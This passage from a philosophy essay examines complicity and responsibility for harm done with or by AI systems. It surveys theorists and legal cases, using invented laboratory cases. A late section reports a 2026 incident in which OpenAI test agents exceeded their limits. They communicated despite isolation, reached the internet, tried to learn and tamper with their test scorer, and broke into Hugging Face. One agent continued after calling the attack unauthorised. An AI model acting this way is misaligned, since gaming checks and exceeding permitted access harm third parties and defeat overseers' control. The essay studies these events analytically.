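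It is less clear that the principle covers the stranger's crime. The Engineer took part in what the laboratory did, but neither she nor the Publisher took part in what the stranger did. They had never heard of him and shared no plan with him. The Seller and his buyer did make the sale together, but the buyer then pursued his own plan. So Kutz's principle explains why members of an organisation are responsible for one another's acts better than it explains why the organisation is responsible for its customers' acts. Kutz could say that the Engineer took part in a harm the laboratory caused, but that assumes the laboratory caused the deaths, which the Publisher will deny.

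### Did the airmen really make no difference?

Kutz's critics think the Dresden bombing is a poor reason to believe that someone can be complicit in a harm without causing it. Even if the firestorm would have happened without a certain airman, he may still be one of its causes, just as each of the two snipers was a cause of their victim's death. Some philosophers, including Michael S. Moore, conclude that an act can cause an event that would have happened without it.

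Others keep closer to the idea of making a difference. Following David Lewis, they ask whether the event would have happened at the same time and in the same way without the person's contribution. Without one of the bombers, the fire would have spread a little differently, so that bomber's crew made a difference in this sense. This test may seem too easy to pass. If a pilot carried a letter from his mother, the raid would have gone very slightly differently had she not posted it. The critics reply that they offer the test only as a necessary condition for being a cause, so the mother may pass it without being a cause of the raid's effects.

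They also object that Kutz leaves out harms that people cause separately. So many boats fished for cod off Newfoundland that the stock would have collapsed even if any one of them had stayed in port, and it is far-fetched to suppose that each fisherman meant to take part in a collective project. Kutz holds people who act alone accountable only if they causally contribute to a harm, and he thinks they don't contribute if it would have happened without them. So he seems unable to hold any of the fishermen accountable. The same problem could arise if a dozen rival laboratories, with no joint project, each published a model and the models together made pathogens easy to design.

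People who take part but do no harm also pose a problem. Suppose a blind young neo-Nazi joins a march, and his mother has secretly replaced the swastikas on his clothes with harmless badges. He looks so odd that the march stirs up less violence than it would have without him. He fully shares the other marchers' intentions, and we can blame him for trying to help them, but it would be absurd to blame him for violence that his presence reduced.

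These objections show that Kutz's examples don't prove his claim. They leave open whether someone who really contributes nothing can still be complicit.

### Making a difference through someone else

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argued that nobody can be complicit in a wrong they had no effect on. He began with Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave man may have to let the lie come into the world, "but not through me". Gardner was puzzled by how a wrong could come into the world through someone who had no effect on it.

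Gardner thought that accomplices and principals both affect the world, but by different causal routes. Suppose I pay a hitman to kill an enemy. The killing and the death are both consequences of what I did, but only the hitman is the killer. Gardner defined killing, roughly, as causing a death in some way other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food kills the child, while a parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child is at most complicit in a killing. Gardner thought the same was true of torture, coercion and many other wrongs. Each person answers directly for their own actions, including those that contribute to someone else's.

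On this account the Publisher killed nobody but may be an accomplice to 10,000 killings, because the stranger used the weights to carry them out. If releasing the model was itself wrong, the Publisher is also the principal in that wrong. The Seller is the principal in the theft and may be an accomplice in whatever the buyer does. The Engineer's contribution to the killings is less direct, since it depended on the Publisher's decision and then the stranger's. But Gardner allowed that a group can be a principal with its members as accomplices, so he could call her an accomplice to the laboratory's release of the model.

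Help that the principal doesn't need is harder for Gardner to explain. Suppose a burglar uses tools I lent him, but would have got in without them. Lending them didn't increase the number of burglaries. Gardner accepts the English rule that I am complicit only if my help actually helped, but he argues that I did make a difference, because I added a burglary to which I contributed. I also removed one to which I would not have contributed, but he says I can't simply cancel one against the other. I may appeal to the burglary that would otherwise have happened only if I lent the tools in order to avoid it. An arms dealer therefore can't defend himself by saying that somebody else would have made the sale, since he sold the weapons to make money.

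This is a good point about justification, but it can't show that the tools contributed to the wrong because, as Gardner admits, it assumes that they did. He requires an actual contribution, whether or not it increases the total amount of wrongdoing. An airman whose bombs fed the fire easily meets this requirement, so Gardner and Kutz can agree that most of the crews at Dresden were complicit. They disagree about people whose help contributed nothing.

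Kutz's reply to Gardner is largely about people whose help may turn out not to be needed, such as someone who gives a burglar a second set of tools in case the first set breaks, or who stands by in case he can't manage alone. Kutz thinks the law does and should treat these people as accomplices, even if the burglar never needs their help. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft of criminal law for American states, says expressly that trying to help is enough.

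Kutz's main example is the memoranda that lawyers at the US Departments of Justice and Defense wrote after the attacks of September 2001, arguing that the laws against torture did not protect many of the prisoners whom American officials were interrogating. Kutz thinks that much of the abuse would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused, and that officials may have requested some of the memoranda to excuse things they had already done. He sees little basis for saying that the lawyers caused the abuse, but he considers them morally tainted by it. But he still requires potential causation, meaning that the accomplice did the sort of thing that could have made a difference.

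A tester who signs a weak safety case after the executives have already decided to release is in much the same position as these lawyers. To judge whether she is complicit, Gardner would need to know whether her signature had any effect, such as reassuring a director who had doubts, but Kutz would not.

Suppose instead that the Engineer spent a year on a component that the laboratory dropped, so that nothing she made is in the model the stranger used. On Gardner's view she is not complicit in the deaths, though it may have been wrong of her to try to contribute. On Kutz's view she is still one of the people who can say "we built it". Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would blame her for the harm provided she took part knowingly. Gardner's verdict seems to me a better account of the deaths, because her work does not help explain them. But Kutz and Lawson are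 right that she can't regard the release as something other people did.

### Soldiers and sleeping look-outs

Bazargan (2013), in *Complicitous Liability in War*, applied Kutz's idea to the question of whom soldiers may kill. Jeff McMahan had proposed that a soldier makes himself liable to attack by contributing to an unjust threat. Seth Lazar replied that many soldiers contribute very little, because they work far from the fighting or are bad at it, while many civilians contribute about as much by paying taxes. If a small contribution is enough for liability, armies may attack huge numbers of civilians. If it is not enough, they may attack hardly any soldiers. Bazargan tries to avoid both results by arguing that people become complicit by enlisting on the unjust side, which taxpayers have not done. Everyone who enlists on that side is complicit, however little he contributes, and may be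 killed if this is necessary to avert an unjust threat from that side.

Bazargan supports this with the case of a bank robbery. The robbers plan to kill the witnesses, and everyone they recruit knows it. One recruit acts as look-out but falls asleep. The robbery would have gone ahead without her, and two witnesses die. Bazargan thinks she bears some liability for the murders although she contributed nothing to them. He asks whether it would be permissible to kill her if that would save the witnesses, and many people would say yes.

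Critics reply that a participant's intention counts against her only if she also contributes to the harm or the risk of it. The look-out arguably added to the risk, since nobody could know beforehand that she would fall asleep or that the gang would not need her. The critics contrast her with a civil servant in wartime Germany who sympathises with the Holocaust and follows the customs of her office, but whose work adds nothing to the killing and who could do nothing to hinder it. Her sympathies are repellent, but they don't seem to make her guilty of murder. And if soldiers are liable because of the risk they add, Lazar's problem returns, because many civilians add as much risk.

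Kutz can accept much of this, because he already requires potential causation. Bazargan can't, because he needs to distinguish soldiers from taxpayers without relying on how much anyone contributes or might contribute. His account still allows for degrees, since people with more central roles are more complicit. In a laboratory, it would make everyone who joined the project complicit in a wrongful release, but the head of training much more so than a junior programmer. Blaming an engineer is also a far milder response than killing a soldier, so participation might be enough for some blame even if it isn't enough to make anyone a legitimate target.

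### What employees say they are doing

Pauer-Studer agrees with Kutz that employees can be complicit in what their organisations do, but she doubts that we can establish this from their intentions. People accused of wrongdoing tend to choose a flattering description of what they were doing. Kutz replies to Miriam that she can't psychologically sustain such a description, but some people deceive themselves well enough to do so.

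Her own example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the courts that the SS ran for its members. From 1943 he investigated embezzlement and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders and persuaded an SS court to issue a warrant against Adolf Eichmann for misappropriating diamonds. He was shocked when he discovered the mass extermination of the Jews, but he could not prosecute Hitler or Himmler, who had ordered it, and he remained an SS judge.

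Morgen did not intend to play a part in the extermination, but Pauer-Studer thinks he was complicit because his description of his own work was incoherent. He claimed to be a judge serving justice under the rule of law, but nobody could be one in a system that had made justice impossible. More generally, she thinks people can't clear themselves by appealing to a professional standard that their institution undermines. She rejects the simpler principle that everyone who works for an organisation is complicit in what it does, because some employees try to subvert the organisation when they discover its crimes.

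A safety tester at an AI laboratory may say that her job is to stop dangerous models from being released. That description makes sense if bad test results can delay a release. It is false if the executives will release the model whatever she finds, even though she may sincerely believe it.

Kutz could reply that Morgen had an intention of the right kind, since he meant to do his part in the work of the SS courts. Pauer-Studer's account is also less useful outside organisations. The Seller has no professional standard to appeal to, so we can't find him complicit by showing that he appealed to one incoherently. Even inside a laboratory, it will be hard to say whether a tester's description of her job is coherent if the laboratory takes its testers seriously about one model and ignores them about the next.

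### Contributing from the outside

The Publisher and the Seller both supplied something to people whose projects they never joined. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013) argues that Kutz's theory handles such helpers badly because he conflates participating in a project with contributing to it. If I give money to a Boy Scout collecting for his troop, I contribute to the troop's project without joining the troop. Likewise, a country can lend ships to one side in a war without entering it.

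On one account, the conditions for complicity are fairly easy to meet. The helper's contribution must be voluntary and not accidental. She must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, that she is contributing to what someone else does and that what he does is wrong. She does not have to want the wrong to happen.

Lepora and Goodin answer the objection that there is no responsibility without intention by saying that a helper does intend her own act. Someone who signs a cheque for a man she knows will buy weapons and kill people intends to sign the cheque, and they see no need for her to intend the killings as well. In another of their examples, you give Sam a match, knowing that he will use it to kill somebody. You may have intended only to give him the match, but they think that once you know what he intends, you can't keep his intention entirely separate from yours.

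A more serious worry is that this makes far too many people complicit. A firm that supplies a laboratory with electricity contributes to the laboratory's work and may know roughly what that work is. The American requirement of purpose would protect the firm. Lepora and Goodin accept that their account covers many people, because in their sense a complicit person merely has a case to answer. A review of *On Complicity and Compromise* adds that the low threshold should encourage people to notice early that they need to justify what they are doing. Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity is sometimes the best option, as it was for Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews.

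Some philosophers use the word differently. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that doing what makes one an accomplice is always blameworthy. Gardner thought we should settle at least some questions of justification before we call anyone an accomplice. Which word we choose matters less than who owes an explanation. On Lepora and Goodin's view, a Publisher who meets their conditions owes an explanation even if the release did far more good than harm.

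It is uncertain whether the Publisher meets these conditions. The release was voluntary, but the conditions about knowledge are easiest to apply when the helper is thinking of a particular wrongdoer, as with Sam and his match. The Publisher could not have found out about this stranger. At most, the Publisher could have known that someone among a very large number of users would probably try something similar, and it is unclear whether that is enough. The Seller was dealing with a single buyer and chose not to ask questions, which looks like culpable ignorance even if the buyer would have lied. The Engineer is complicit if she knew enough about the model and the plan to release it. But so are any of her colleagues who knew as much, and we would still want to distinguish them from the person who made the decision.

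### How much blame?

Lepora and Goodin say an accomplice's blame depends on four factors: how bad the principal's wrong was, how responsible the accomplice was for contributing to it, how much she contributed, and how far she shared the principal's purpose. The first factor measures how bad the wrong itself was, not how guilty the principal was. Suppose one man forces another to shoot a woman by threatening to kill the shooter's wife. The shooter does the worse thing, but he acts under duress, so the man who threatened him is more to blame. By the same reasoning, the Publisher would be no less to blame if the stranger were insane.

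Lepora and Goodin write their formula as a "function of" these four factors, which leaves open how to combine them. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives a version that we can calculate:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

This version is consistent with Lepora and Goodin's statement that someone who is not responsible for contributing is not to blame at all. If responsibility is zero, both halves of the formula are zero, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero. It is also consistent with their view that a helper can be to blame without sharing the principal's purpose, because the first half can be positive when the second is zero.

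The table applies the formula to our cases, with numbers chosen only for illustration. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1. The Engineer did a thousandth of the work and only partly understood where it might lead. The Publisher made the decision and had some idea of the risk. The Seller gets full responsibility because he deliberately avoided asking. None of the three wanted anyone to die. The last row describes an engineer who did the same work as the Engineer but hoped somebody would use the model for mass murder.

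| Helper | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame if badness is 100 | Blame if badness is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Publisher | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 21 | 2,100 |
| Seller | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Engineer who wants the deaths | 1 | 0.001 | 50 | 50.1 | 60 |

If badness is 100, the three helpers who wanted no deaths rank in a plausible order. The Engineer's 0.05 does not acquit her, because it measures only how much she is to blame. Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, distinguish the degree of a person's blame from its scope, meaning what she is to blame for. They think the scope is wider when the members of a group share intentions, influence one another and have common knowledge of what they are doing. Colleagues in a laboratory often meet these conditions to some extent, so the Engineer might be slightly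 to blame for everything the laboratory did. This is close to what Kutz says about the airmen.

The engineer who wants the deaths scores 50.1, well above the Seller, and 50 of those points come from her shared purpose. The formula has no fixed maximum for shared purpose, so we could as easily have given her 5 points or 500. Her rank also depends on the units we use for badness, because badness appears only in the first half of the formula. In the last column, we count one point for each death and change nothing else. She now scores 60, far below the Publisher and the Seller, although nobody has done or wanted anything different. The other three scores are each 100 times larger, so their order stays the same.

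The formula has other odd results. Since its second half ignores badness, an engineer who fully shares a petty thief's purpose gets as many extra points as one who fully shares a mass murderer's. And if we enter zero for contribution, someone who only wanted the deaths still scores 50. Lepora and Goodin would reject this, since they say in their précis *On complicity and compromise* that causally inert involvement falls short of complicity. So we have to check that a person contributed, or at least could have, before we use the formula.

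We could avoid most of these problems by measuring shared purpose from 0 to 1 and multiplying it by badness:

blame = responsibility × badness × (contribution + shared purpose)

If the malicious engineer's shared purpose is 0.5, she again scores 50.1 when badness is 100, and she scores higher than the Seller whatever units we use. But if it is 0.2, she scores 20.1, which is lower than both the Seller and the Publisher. Lepora and Goodin offer their formula as a "decision heuristic", and it makes us consider each factor separately. But we can't use it to work out how much wanting 10,000 deaths should count against someone who did a thousandth of the work, compared with selling the weights to a buyer without asking what he wants them for.

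## Who answers when a free user, or the AI system itself, does the harm?

The Publisher could object that all these theories of complicity underrate the stranger's choice. The stranger was sane, nobody threatened him, and he knew what the pathogen would do. Lawyers have long thought that a free choice like his can break the causal link between an earlier person's act and the harm. If so, the Publisher may have to answer for a careless release but not for the 10,000 deaths.

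### Free choices and broken chains

H. L. A. Hart, who told the story of the drunken sea captain, defended the lawyers' view in *Causation in the Law* (1959), written with Tony Honoré. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. If a light breeze spreads it, he has burned down the forest. But suppose the flames are about to go out when a second man, acting independently, pours petrol on them. Then the second man, not the first, burned down the forest, even though it would still be standing if the first had put out his cigarette. Hart and Honoré thought that we trace the cause of a harm back through breezes and other ordinary events, but stop at a person who freely and deliberately brought it about.

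Their conditions for a free choice are demanding, so someone who acts under a threat, by mistake, in self-defence or out of duty does not break the chain of causation, and neither does a small child. English courts make similar distinctions under the doctrine of *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act). In *R v Kennedy* (2007), Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because the other man was an adult who had freely chosen to inject himself, knowing what the drug was. In *R v Pagett* (1983), by contrast, Pagett fired at police officers while using a girl as a shield, and they shot back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter because the officers were defending themselves and doing their duty.

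A hitman's free choice doesn't clear the person who hired him. The American legal scholar Sanford Kadish explained that we need a law of complicity because we don't usually think of one person as causing another's free act, so courts need some other basis for punishing people who help with a crime. But the Publisher could still escape liability under this account, because the stranger's choice means that the Publisher did not cause the deaths, and a court that requires accomplices to intend to help would find that the Publisher had no such intention.

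There is good reason to limit people's responsibility for what others later do with their help. A chemistry teacher who had to answer for everything her pupils later did with chemistry would be wise to stop teaching. It is less clear whether the limit should depend on how free the later choice was or on how easily the earlier person could have foreseen it.

### Foreseeable misuse

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, argued in *Causing Voluntary Actions* (1970) that people often cause one another to act voluntarily. A shop that halves its prices can expect a crowd, even though every customer comes freely. Feinberg thought that the more predictable a person's act is, the less it breaks the causal chain, whether or not the act is voluntary.

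Courts often reach results that fit Feinberg's view. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief came in and took some jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the decorator had to pay because the risk of theft was the reason he should have locked the door. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts* has a similar rule. If my conduct is negligent because a third person is likely to do something, his doing it doesn't free me from liability, even if it is a crime.

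Hart and Honoré could accept the decision about the decorator. They did not think he caused the theft, but they recognised a separate basis for liability in giving someone an opportunity that people commonly exploit to do harm. This brings them much closer to Feinberg than their forest fire example suggests. They can hold an earlier person liable for someone else's free and foreseeable crime if he had a duty to guard against it, while Feinberg would say that he helped to cause it.

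The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in a passage quoted by Kiener in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), holds that someone can be fully responsible for a harm without being solely responsible for it. He rejects the common picture of responsibility as a pie, in which a bigger slice for the stranger leaves a smaller one for the Publisher. Another wrongdoer's involvement is neither an excuse nor a justification, so it can't by itself reduce what I have to answer for. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the Publisher is responsible for the deaths, only that if the Publisher is responsible, the stranger's guilt doesn't reduce that responsibility.

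### The Publisher, and a developer with safeguards

The choices of a large population can be predictable even when each person chooses freely and is very unlikely to do anything wrong. This matters if the Publisher's responsibility depends on what it should have been able to foresee. Suppose ten million people download the model and each has a one in five million chance of trying to make a pathogen with it. (These numbers are invented.) The Publisher should then expect about two attempts, with about an 86% chance of at least one, even though no one could have predicted what this particular stranger would do.

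The decorator's case suggests that knowing "somebody will probably try" can be enough to count as foreseeing a murder, although the Publisher may reply that this is too vague. The decorator had no idea which thief would come or when. He only had to know that unlocked houses attract thieves. The Publisher is in a similar position if the laboratory's own tests showed that the model could help a novice make a pathogen. The Publisher's position is much better if careful tests found nothing. How much the Publisher had to know to be reckless or merely negligent is a separate question.

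Suppose that a developer keeps the weights private and adds safeguards, and that a user spends three weeks getting round them before making the same pathogen. The user's persistence makes it clear that he acted deliberately, so Hart and Honoré would readily say that he, not the developer, caused the deaths. But the developer's blame depends mainly on how good the safeguards were. If skilled testers had tried for months and failed to get round them, the developer took reasonable care and doesn't need to argue that the user broke the causal chain. If the testers had succeeded in an afternoon and the developer released the model anyway, it failed to take reasonable care because it knew the safeguards were weak.

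Adding safeguards also shows that the developer expected misuse, which makes it harder for the developer to call the misuse a surprise. On Feinberg's view, this doesn't put careful developers in a worse position than careless ones, because misuse is at least as expectable without safeguards. The Publisher gets less credit for adding safeguards than a developer with private weights does, because people can remove the safeguards more easily once they have downloaded the weights.

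### When nobody chose the harm

If the Deployer's AI agent is not a moral agent, there is no principal wrongdoer for the Deployer to be an accomplice to. But the Deployer also can't blame an intervening agent. In Hart and Honoré's example, the AI agent would be more like the breeze that spreads a fire than the man who pours petrol on it.

Existing law mostly takes this view of AI. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that AI systems lack legal personhood and that courts do not regard them as capable of a guilty mind. California has gone a little further. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it narrow. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability,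 so a company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Without complicity, we need another way to connect the Deployer to the deaths. Lawyers already have several ways of dealing with harm done by something that can't be guilty.

One of them is the innocent agent. In 1840 an English court heard the case of Catherine Michael, who gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison and told her it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old child found it and gave it to the baby, who died. The court held Michael guilty of murder because the child was in effect her instrument. This model works well for someone who orders an AI agent to kill, but not for the Deployer, who wanted nobody dead, because it requires a person with a guilty mind behind the innocent one.

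Krook imagines a case without that person. An AI agent with a lawful goal goes beyond its instructions and hires people through an online labour platform, each to carry out one harmless-looking part of a crime. The people are innocent agents because they don't know they are contributing to a crime, but the system that hired them has no guilty mind either.

The keeper of a dangerous animal seems a closer match. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a trained elephant took fright at a small dog and knocked down a booth, injuring a woman. The judge accepted that this elephant was about as dangerous as a cow, but he held the circus liable because elephants as a kind are dangerous. The keeper of a dog was traditionally liable only if he knew that this particular dog was likely to bite. Like the circus, the Deployer chose to keep something powerful that acts by itself, and profits from it.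 But the circus did not design its elephant, whereas the Deployer, or a developer further up the chain, trained the system and could have trained it differently. People also lack the centuries of experience with new models that they have with elephants and dogs, so it is hard to say which of the two rules should apply.

If we treat the system as a defective product, we can take its design into account. Manufacturers in many countries must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. Florida's attorney general used this idea, among others, when he sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint alleges both negligence and strict liability, which requires no fault, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. But it is hard to say what counts as a defect in a system that behaves well a million times and then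 does something terrible. European law has also long allowed producers a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and an AI company is likely to use that defence.

The rules about animals and products determine only who must pay compensation. A circus that took every possible care still owes compensation when its animal hurts someone, but it has done nothing wrong. We don't need any of these models to blame the Deployer for skipping the test, because that was careless. The models matter when people die even though everyone involved was careful.

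### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Krook summarises his argument, we normally hold manufacturers responsible for faults in their products. But a machine that learns may behave in ways its manufacturer can neither predict nor control, and it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer for it. The user cannot predict what the machine will do either. Society then has to choose between banning such machines and accepting that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

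Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, we would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow thought the aircraft's programmers were no more responsible than parents are for children who have left home, because an autonomous weapon can by definition make choices its programmers did not predict. He also thought it unfair to blame the officer who sent the weapon out for a target she did not choose. That leaves the weapon, but Sparrow thought we could not punish something that can't suffer. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

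He infers too quickly that someone who can't predict a choice isn't responsible for it. An officer who uses a weapon she knows is unpredictable chooses to risk other people's lives. If the risk was unreasonable, we can blame her for the deaths that result, just as we blame a drunk driver who could not have predicted whom he would hit. So unpredictability alone doesn't create a gap in responsibility. The Deployer, for example, passed up a chance to find out about the danger and can't use the agent's unpredictability as an excuse.

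The case is harder when the risk was reasonable and everyone took proper care. The deaths may then be a tragic accident for which nobody deserves blame, as when a new medicine passes every test and still kills a few patients. Most of us don't think the medicine case reveals a gap in morality. But the comparison is less comforting when the machine chose its victims and killed them for what look like reasons, and the victims' families may feel that someone owes them more than regret.

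### Many people who must answer

Kiener thinks that harm done by AI leaves too many people responsible, and that we have been wrong to worry about too few. By "responsible" he means answerable. A person is answerable if others can sensibly ask her to give her reasons for what she did, and the people she harmed may have a right to hear them. He proposes that to be answerable for a harm, it is enough that she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault.

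His main example is Bernard Williams's case of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child in an accident he could not have foreseen. Many philosophers deny that the driver is answerable for the accident, because it reflects nothing about his judgment. Kiener argues that he is answerable, because everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people, and this man hit someone. It would be callous of him to tell the child's parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and some assurance that he was taking care, although a short answer may be enough.

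Kiener supports this with Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after we fail to do what it requires. If I fail to take my children to the beach today, I should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer keep the child safe, so he should do the next best thing, which Kiener thinks includes answering to the parents. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive, but offers it as the best explanation of why the driver may not simply walk away.

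Kiener then replaces the driver with a self-driving car. Carol designed its software, which sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the software and the tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener says that Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole accident, and so must any testers, regulators and consultants who each made a small contribution. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong their obligation to answer is, and whom the victims should approach first, but not whether they are answerable. Suppose instead that Carol wrote a faulty backup system that would have crashed the car if Dan's settings had not already done so. Then only Dan has to answer, because Carol's system never did anything.

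On this account, the engineers who trained the Deployer's agent may have to answer for the deaths even if they worked carefully. The company that supplied their electricity probably doesn't have to, since it had no obligation to guard against such deaths. The account also improves on a common defence of the Publisher. If publishing dangerous weights comes with a duty to guard against their misuse, and the release counts as one of the causes of the deaths, the Publisher can't dismiss the deaths as someone else's concern, even if the release was reasonable.

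But Matthias and Sparrow were worried about blame and punishment, and Kiener says that a person can avert blame by showing that she took due care. His account therefore fills a gap in answerability but leaves the gap in blame open. That may be right, since it would be unfair to blame careful people merely because somebody died. The victims' families might still be dissatisfied if hundreds of people gave sincere explanations and none admitted fault. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people in practice.

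Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, agrees that the number of people involved matters, but argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two problems that philosophers were discussing long before anyone built a learning machine. If only individuals can be responsible, the gap is the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to a result that we struggle to find anyone responsible for it. If we drop that assumption, the question is whether a collective such as a company can be responsible in its own right.

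This fits large laboratories well, but it fits less well when a lone hobbyist carefully trains an agent at home and it does something dreadful that nobody could have predicted. Only one person trained it, and no company was involved, yet we still seem to have Matthias's problem. Llorca Albareda could reply that the hobbyist relied on data and software from thousands of other people. That is true, but it doesn't explain the difficulty, because we would be just as puzzled if she had written everything herself.

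Luciano Floridi's *Faultless Responsibility* (2016) deals with harms that arise from many small acts, each harmless or nearly so. He proposes holding everyone in the network that produced the harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless they can show that they were not really involved. If people know this in advance, they have a reason to watch one another and to fix the network before it does more damage. This could be a sensible rule for an AI company whose departments all assume that another department is checking for danger. But Floridi justifies the rule by its good effects on future behaviour, so an engineer who had done everything right could accept that it was useful and still deny that she deserved any blame.

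### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The harm was small compared with the deaths in our invented cases, but the incident shows how these theories apply to a real company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), "no human directed" the agents' actions.

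OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents were communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Redwood Research estimates that about 700 attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason in the agents' recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it.

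People at OpenAI had made several decisions that mattered. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company turned off certain safeguards so that the test would measure everything the models could do. That is a respectable reason, and OpenAI did harm while running a test, which makes its case quite different from that of the Deployer, who skipped one. The company also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI now estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

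OpenAI also had warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent communicating in ways OpenAI had not intended and gaining access to the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to one of the tests but advised no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Staff took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they had found, but the leaders in charge of the response did not realize how significant the agents' communication was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not discover its part in the attack until 20 July.

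The next day OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as publicly claiming responsibility. OpenAI accepted causal responsibility, accepted that securing and monitoring the tests was its job, and wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". In the shorter of its two August accounts, OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it says only that they "could" have. Saying "should" is close to admitting fault, whereas a company can say "could" about almost any accident. The shorter account names no individual who made the wrong decision.

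Others disagree about how much OpenAI has to answer for. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). A critic in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* thought that talk of models "going rogue" shifted the blame from the company to the model. In September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

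California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed another suit on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the attack was the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This reply doesn't help much against the claim that the attack was predictable, because OpenAI could have prepared for a known problem. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has yet tested the state's allegations.

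Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack anyone, so the innocent-agent model doesn't apply. The defective-product model also fits poorly, since the agents mainly ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The rules about animals fit best. Even if we treat the agents like a dog, whose keeper is liable only if they knew it bites, staff had seen the agents get around their restrictions several times before the intrusion.

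There seems to be no responsibility gap at the level of the company. OpenAI had evidence that the agents were getting round their restrictions, and it could have stopped the tests, even though it could not have predicted every step, partly because the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses in other companies' software.

The individuals involved are an example of the many hands that Llorca Albareda describes. The team in May saw one part of the pattern, the staff on call in June judged a single alert, and the leaders in July didn't know what the team had seen. Each may have made a small, understandable mistake. Kiener would ask all of them to explain themselves to Hugging Face, but it may be fairer to blame mostly whoever was responsible for getting warnings to the right people.

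The public evidence isn't good enough to say who that was. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to examine only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so their investigation did not cover the safeguards or OpenAI's own decisions. Most of what we know about those decisions comes from OpenAI, which is now defending itself in court.

### If the system is a moral agent

The agents' recorded reasoning doesn't settle whether any of them was a principal. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as arguably unauthorised but carried on. Others concluded that what was happening was unethical and took no part. If a person left notes like these, we would say that she knew right from wrong. But a model trained on a vast amount of human writing might produce the same words without understanding them or caring about anything.

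If such systems really are moral agents, though, the system that does the harm would be the principal, and the Deployer could be its accomplice. We would have to ask what the Deployer knew about the system's intentions, as we do with someone who gives Sam a match. The Deployer could also argue that the system's free choice broke the causal chain between the deployment and the harm.

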